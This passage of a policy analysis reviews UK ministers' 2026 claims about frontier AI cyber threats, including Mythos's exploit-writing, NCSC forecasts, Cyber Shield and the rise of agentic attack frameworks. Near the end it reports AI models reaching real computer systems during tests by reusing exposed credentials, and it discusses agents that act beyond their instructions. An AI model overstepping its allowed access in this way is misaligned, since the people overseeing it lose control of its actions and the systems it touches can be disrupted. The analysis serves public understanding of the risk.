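An attacker must find a flaw and then exploit it, and Mythos had improved most at exploiting flaws. Anthropic gave its models Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla had since patched and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181.

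Jarvis said that Mythos had "autonomously found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities across major operating systems", but Anthropic's thousands also included flaws in browsers and other software. He added that it had uncovered critical flaws that human experts and automated tools had missed for over two decades. This combines two of Anthropic's examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The other was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without noticing a problem. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical.

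Jarvis did not mention that the slow pace of patching was partly deliberate. Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them on, to avoid swamping the software's maintainers. The backlog therefore reflects the time it takes to check reports as well as to write patches. Anthropic also reports flaws to the people who can fix them, and a flaw that only they and Anthropic know about does no harm until an attacker finds it too.

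"Critical systems" is also ambiguous. The evidence is strong if Jarvis meant widely used software, but in April it was much thinner for power stations and hospitals. The Institute's Cooling Tower simulation focuses on operational technology, and the version of Mythos tested by then could not complete it. The model got stuck on the office computers, so the Institute drew no conclusion about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

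For most businesses, the thousands of zero-days may matter less than known flaws whose patches they have not installed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that these known flaws cause a large share of real-world harm and are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch shows where the problem was. Carlini and colleagues had already reported in April that Mythos could turn a published flaw into a working exploit with no human help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. The NCSC had warned about this exposure window in 2024 and 2025, and its forecast was holding up well.

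### How experts responded

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, was more measured on the day Jarvis spoke. Manthorpe (2026), in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, quotes him calling models such as Mythos "warning shots". But he said he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". He agreed with Jarvis about speed, saying the time available to apply critical patches was falling from days to minutes.

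Horne's conference speech also covered threats other than AI. Tabahriti (2026) reported for Reuters that he called ransomware and other crime the most common risk to organisations, and said most of the gravest incidents now came directly or indirectly from states. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* summarises an article in which Horne wrote that AI would make flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit, but that the long-term effect could be good if suppliers used it to repair their products. Carlini and colleagues also expected defenders to gain the advantage eventually, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

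Some in the industry backed the minister. In *Minister's cyber speech*, Rowe quotes David Shepherd of the security company Ivanti, who said that Mythos and a rival OpenAI model were lowering the barrier to sophisticated attacks, and that criminals were using AI to work out in under 72 hours how to exploit newly patched flaws. He gave no evidence for that figure in the quoted remarks, and his company sells security products, but the figure is consistent with the NCSC's statement that the gap was already down to days.

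Others thought the alarm went beyond the evidence. Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit, said "the jury is still out" on whether Mythos was the fundamental threat that Anthropic described, because the Institute could not tell whether it would beat a well-defended system. In *Mythos or mirage*, written for Airbus's security business, Jowers (2026) warned that the marketing of such models hid the operational burdens they place on the security teams that adopt them. The newer version did better in simulations in May, which partly answered Quinn's objection, but those simulations still did not show how the model would perform against active defenders.

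Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* identified the main risk to companies as their more mundane failure to update systems or use basic protections such as a second check at login. Jarvis had similarly called basic cyber hygiene "the absolute minimum" for any serious organisation.

### The answer of 8 June

On 8 June, three days before he left for the Ministry of Defence, Jarvis answered a written question from an MP who had asked whether the Cabinet Office had assessed the potential impact of AI-enabled attacks on critical national infrastructure, and whether it would publish updated guidance. Jarvis wrote that AI capabilities were accelerating, "presenting both risks and opportunities for cyber security". He cited the Government's work with infrastructure operators, its published evaluations of new models and the £90 million for cyber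 resilience that he had announced in Glasgow. He did not say whether the Cabinet Office had made an assessment or would publish new guidance, and he did not repeat any of the three claims from his speech.

According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's Horne said in a speech that month that attackers would likely be using AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure.

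## The call for AI-powered defence and what followed by December 2026

Later in his Glasgow speech, Jarvis asked AI companies to work with the Government to develop AI systems that could protect the country's most important networks by finding and fixing vulnerabilities on their own, "at a speed and scale no human can match". He called the work "a generational endeavour" and said ministers would set out a formal agenda "in due course".

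Jarvis said the defensive tools that frontier AI companies had begun to sell were useful for the wider economy. But he thought critical national infrastructure needed "a fundamentally different approach", and that the state could not protect it simply by buying off-the-shelf products. He did not explain why, beyond describing what each side could contribute. The Government had classified intelligence about the threat, gathered over decades, and the companies had commercial speed and the engineers to build at scale. A product developed without that intelligence might overlook the methods that hostile states prefer. Another possible reason, which Jarvis did not mention, is that infrastructure contains a lot of old operational technology, where a badly judged automatic repair could stop a physical process.

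His offer to ordinary businesses was more modest. Companies that sign the Cyber Resilience Pledge promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's Early Warning service and require Cyber Essentials certificates across their supply chains. None of these commitments involves using AI. The Government would list the signatories online as examples of good practice. Baroness Lloyd had already written to more than 180 leading businesses about the pledge, according to the UK Government. Jarvis also announced £90 million for cyber resilience over three years, partly for small and medium-sized firms. The technology department and the NCSC would spend it through their existing schemes.

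The next day, 23 April, the Labour MP Adam Thompson asked what the Cabinet Office was doing to improve national security. Jarvis mentioned his appeal to AI companies, the £90 million and a £250 million investment at the Clyde naval base. Thompson then asked about defence suppliers, so Jarvis did not have to explain how a partnership with AI companies would work.

### Dependence, cost and voluntary promises

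A national defence that relies on frontier models would depend on the few companies that make them, most of them American. Those companies can raise prices or withdraw a model, and they must answer to their own government. For example, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Security Institute regained early access to new American models in October 2026, after the White House had asked laboratories to hold them back. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would not say how long the access would last.

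Narayan responded to the worry about dependence by saying that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". He was supporting a spending package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which included another £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. But the package also included a laboratory for biological threats that would receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Government was accepting more help from American firms while trying to build up domestic ones.

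The pledge could be expensive for small firms. A large company that signs it has to demand certificates from its suppliers, and a small supplier that cannot manage the paperwork may lose the contract. The £90 million comes to £30 million a year, or less than £6 a year for each of Britain's more than five million small and medium-sized businesses, and in practice most will get nothing. Lloyd called the three actions practical and achievable and said there was "no good reason not to act". That is a fair description for the large companies she had written to, but their suppliers would do much of the work.

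A voluntary pledge is also most likely to attract companies that already take security seriously. Jarvis answered in Glasgow that no government can make every organisation's decisions for it. This explains why businesses must act, but not why the Government should let them choose whether to. The better answer is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would strengthen legal protection for essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. It would do little directly for retailers and carmakers, the victims Jarvis had talked about most.

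### The plan, the pledge and the bill

Jarvis had promised to publish the National Cyber Action Plan in the summer, and more than 500 businesses and other organisations had contributed to it by April. It was still "upcoming" on 12 October, when Narayan told Parliament that the Security Minister would use it to set out the Government's approach to cyber security "for the age of AI". Narayan gave no reason for the delay, though the change of Prime Minister and the abolition of the technology department in July may help to explain it.

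What happened to the pledge is less clear. Jarvis said in his speech that it would launch in the summer, but according to the press release the formal launch would be "later this year". Narayan's October statement covers both the plan and the bill but does not mention the pledge.

On 12 October the bill was still in the House of Lords. Narayan said ministers were considering how to strengthen it because AI was advancing so fast, for example by having organisations report near misses as well as incidents. He promised to consult the operators who would have to carry out any new duties. Such changes might make the law more useful, but the Government was still deciding what it wanted from a bill the Commons had already passed.

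*Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which MPs warned that the UK was unprepared for future threats. A House of Lords committee had also recently criticised the Government's preparations.

### Cyber Shield

The national defence capability has made more progress than the other promises. Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*, reported that by July it was called Cyber Shield and the NCSC was looking for AI partners to help build it. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it as a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response", where "agentic" refers to systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This description is broader than the one Jarvis gave in Glasgow, because it includes detecting and responding to attacks as well as repairing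 flaws.

In October the Chancellor, John Healey, gave the programme £60 million, including £25 million for a challenge fund for British AI and security firms. HM Treasury also announced preparatory work on a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. A separate £70 million will pay for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Galbraith (2026) argued in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of the two programmes would depend on execution as well as technology.

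Two pilots inside government are the best evidence so far that the idea can work. Narayan said they had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of computer code belonging to 18 departments, and he announced an urgent extension of the work. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls them only "potential" vulnerabilities. Narayan did not say how serious they were or how many ordinary scanning tools would have found, so the total does not show how much frontier AI added.

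Finding flaws in code is also the easier part of what Jarvis proposed. In September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument. An attacker's AI system gets immediate feedback because an exploit either works or doesn't, and such clear feedback suits automated tools. Defenders often lack it. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a failed repair can take down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon gave the examples of a patch that disables remote access and a firewall rule that stops part of a business from working.

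He concluded that a person still has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. This is hard to reconcile with Jarvis's remark that Britain could not fight "a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy". If someone has to approve every repair, waiting for approval will limit how far AI can shorten the time systems are exposed, however quickly it finds the flaw and writes the patch.

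Chismon thought defenders should still pursue the idea, starting with low-risk jobs such as summarising reports for human analysts. He suggested judging other uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The government pilots do fairly well on reversibility, since programmers can test a change to source code before it reaches a live system and undo it if necessary. An automatic change to the controls of a power station would do badly on most of these criteria. Chismon said that agentic defence was not ready to be relied on, and that organisations should keep improving their security in the traditional way while researchers work on it. So five months after Jarvis's speech, the agency building Cyber Shield did not yet know how to make its most ambitious part safe.

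### Narayan takes over the subject

Jarvis appears to have said very little about AI in public since he returned as Security Minister in July. In a two-sentence quotation in HM Treasury's October announcement, he said the new money would help Britain use AI for national security and stay "one step ahead" of people who want to use it to do harm. He did not repeat his claims from April or discuss how the threat had changed. He has no known speech on AI and cyber threats between July and early December.

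Narayan, who now sits in the Cabinet, spoke about it instead. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He argued from this that government needs its own experts on AI as well as new laws.

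Narayan also took a different tone towards AI companies from Jarvis, who had invited them to become partners in national defence. The Cabinet Office reported that Narayan told them to listen when their scientists warn of serious dangers, and to hold back any system whose risks they cannot control. The two messages are compatible, but Narayan treated the companies as a possible source of danger.

Narayan's warnings grew stronger over the autumn. In October, he said a major attack like a recent breach of Australian healthcare was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On 3 November, he told a Bloomberg conference that a breach was "extremely likely" in both the public and private sectors. Unlike "highly likely", that phrase has no fixed meaning on the probability yardstick. The prediction was also safe, since the NCSC was already dealing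 with several nationally significant incidents a week. His admission that neither the Government nor businesses were ready was more informative, and blunter than anything Jarvis had said in April.

### What the NCSC reported in November and December

The NCSC published its annual review that same week. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which sounds certain. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reported only that such attacks were "likely" by 2028, matching what Horne had said in June. Horne blamed decades of "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI can now uncover.

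The review also covers more kinds of crime than the 2027 assessment, which said little about social engineering. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* lists ransomware, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and social engineering among the activities that AI is highly likely to make more efficient and larger in scale. A newer forecast, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), extends the period covered to 2028.

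A report of what attackers were already doing was more important than any of these forecasts. In late September Martin had written that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that there had not yet been a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". Security testers originally built this kind of software to probe their clients' defences. Attackers were combining it with cheap open models, or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers.

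The NCSC identified Artex as the most prominent framework. Hackers had reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. These tools work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. They also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

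None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited in this way were new. The NCSC said that good ordinary security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It gave the example of a forgotten digital key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI system could now find in minutes. This supports the NCSC's 2025 forecast that most of the extra harm would come from familiar methods. It is also stronger evidence for Jarvis's statement that AI was automating attacks than anything he could cite in April. But the NCSC gave no figures for the rise, and better detection or more reporting by victims could account for some of it.

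On 1 December, Haigh (2026) wrote on the NCSC's blog, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in frontier AI had changed the calculation of risk for every organisation. A test by the AI Security Institute prompted the post. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network the Institute has built, although its designers had not planted a flaw for them to find. In April the best result had been on a deliberately weak network.

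The NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet. The second measure helps even against zero-days, because attackers cannot easily exploit a flaw in a machine they cannot reach.

The table compares the NCSC's position at the end of 2026 with its 2027 assessment.

| Subject | May 2025, for the period to 2027 | November and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
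| Efficiency and scale | AI will almost certainly make parts of intrusion more effective and efficient. | AI will highly likely make hostile activity more efficient and larger in scale. |
| Critical infrastructure | There is a realistic possibility that critical systems will become more vulnerable, if defences lag. | AI-enabled attacks are likely by 2028. |
| Automation | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely. | Attacks with agentic tools have risen markedly since September. Two models have solved the hardest test network. |
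| Methods | Most of the extra harm will come from familiar methods. | The weaknesses that attackers exploit are not new. |

The NCSC's position on automation went furthest beyond what it had said before. Its 2025 judgement still has a year to run, but a chance of one in three or four now looks low. However, the real attacks it described in November were much simpler than the test, and it did not say that they ran without human direction from start to finish. On critical infrastructure, it moved from a conditional warning about weakness to a forecast of actual attacks, and allowed a year longer for them to happen. On efficiency, it used a phrase that expressed a lower probability than before, probably because the judgement was worded differently, since the evidence had only grown stronger.

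### Agents that act without an attacker

Jarvis and the 2027 assessment both treated AI as something that human attackers use. On 20 February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the Government's public list of the emergencies it prepares for, would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis replied five days later but did not say whether it would. He said the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and that the technology department had its own AI risk register, which included loss of control.

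Martin reported that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In October Narayan told Parliament that the risk of serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions" was growing. He said the Government was working with the NCSC and the AI Security Institute to plan its response to such incidents, and was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could cover loss of control. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident might spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually deal with. In under eight months, ministers had gone from describing a chronic risk to planning an emergency response. Narayan did not say whether the scenario would enter the National Risk Register.

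Many of the same precautions work against both criminals and stray AI agents. Removing an exposed password, for example, stops either from using it. But sanctions and arrests, which Jarvis had discussed in Parliament in March, cannot deter an AI system that nobody has told to attack. Investigators would also have to work out whether there was an attacker before they knew how to respond.

The same risk applies to the defence Jarvis proposed. Cyber Shield would let AI agents change systems that hospitals and power companies depend on, and an agent that went beyond its instructions could cause the kind of disruption that hostile states want.
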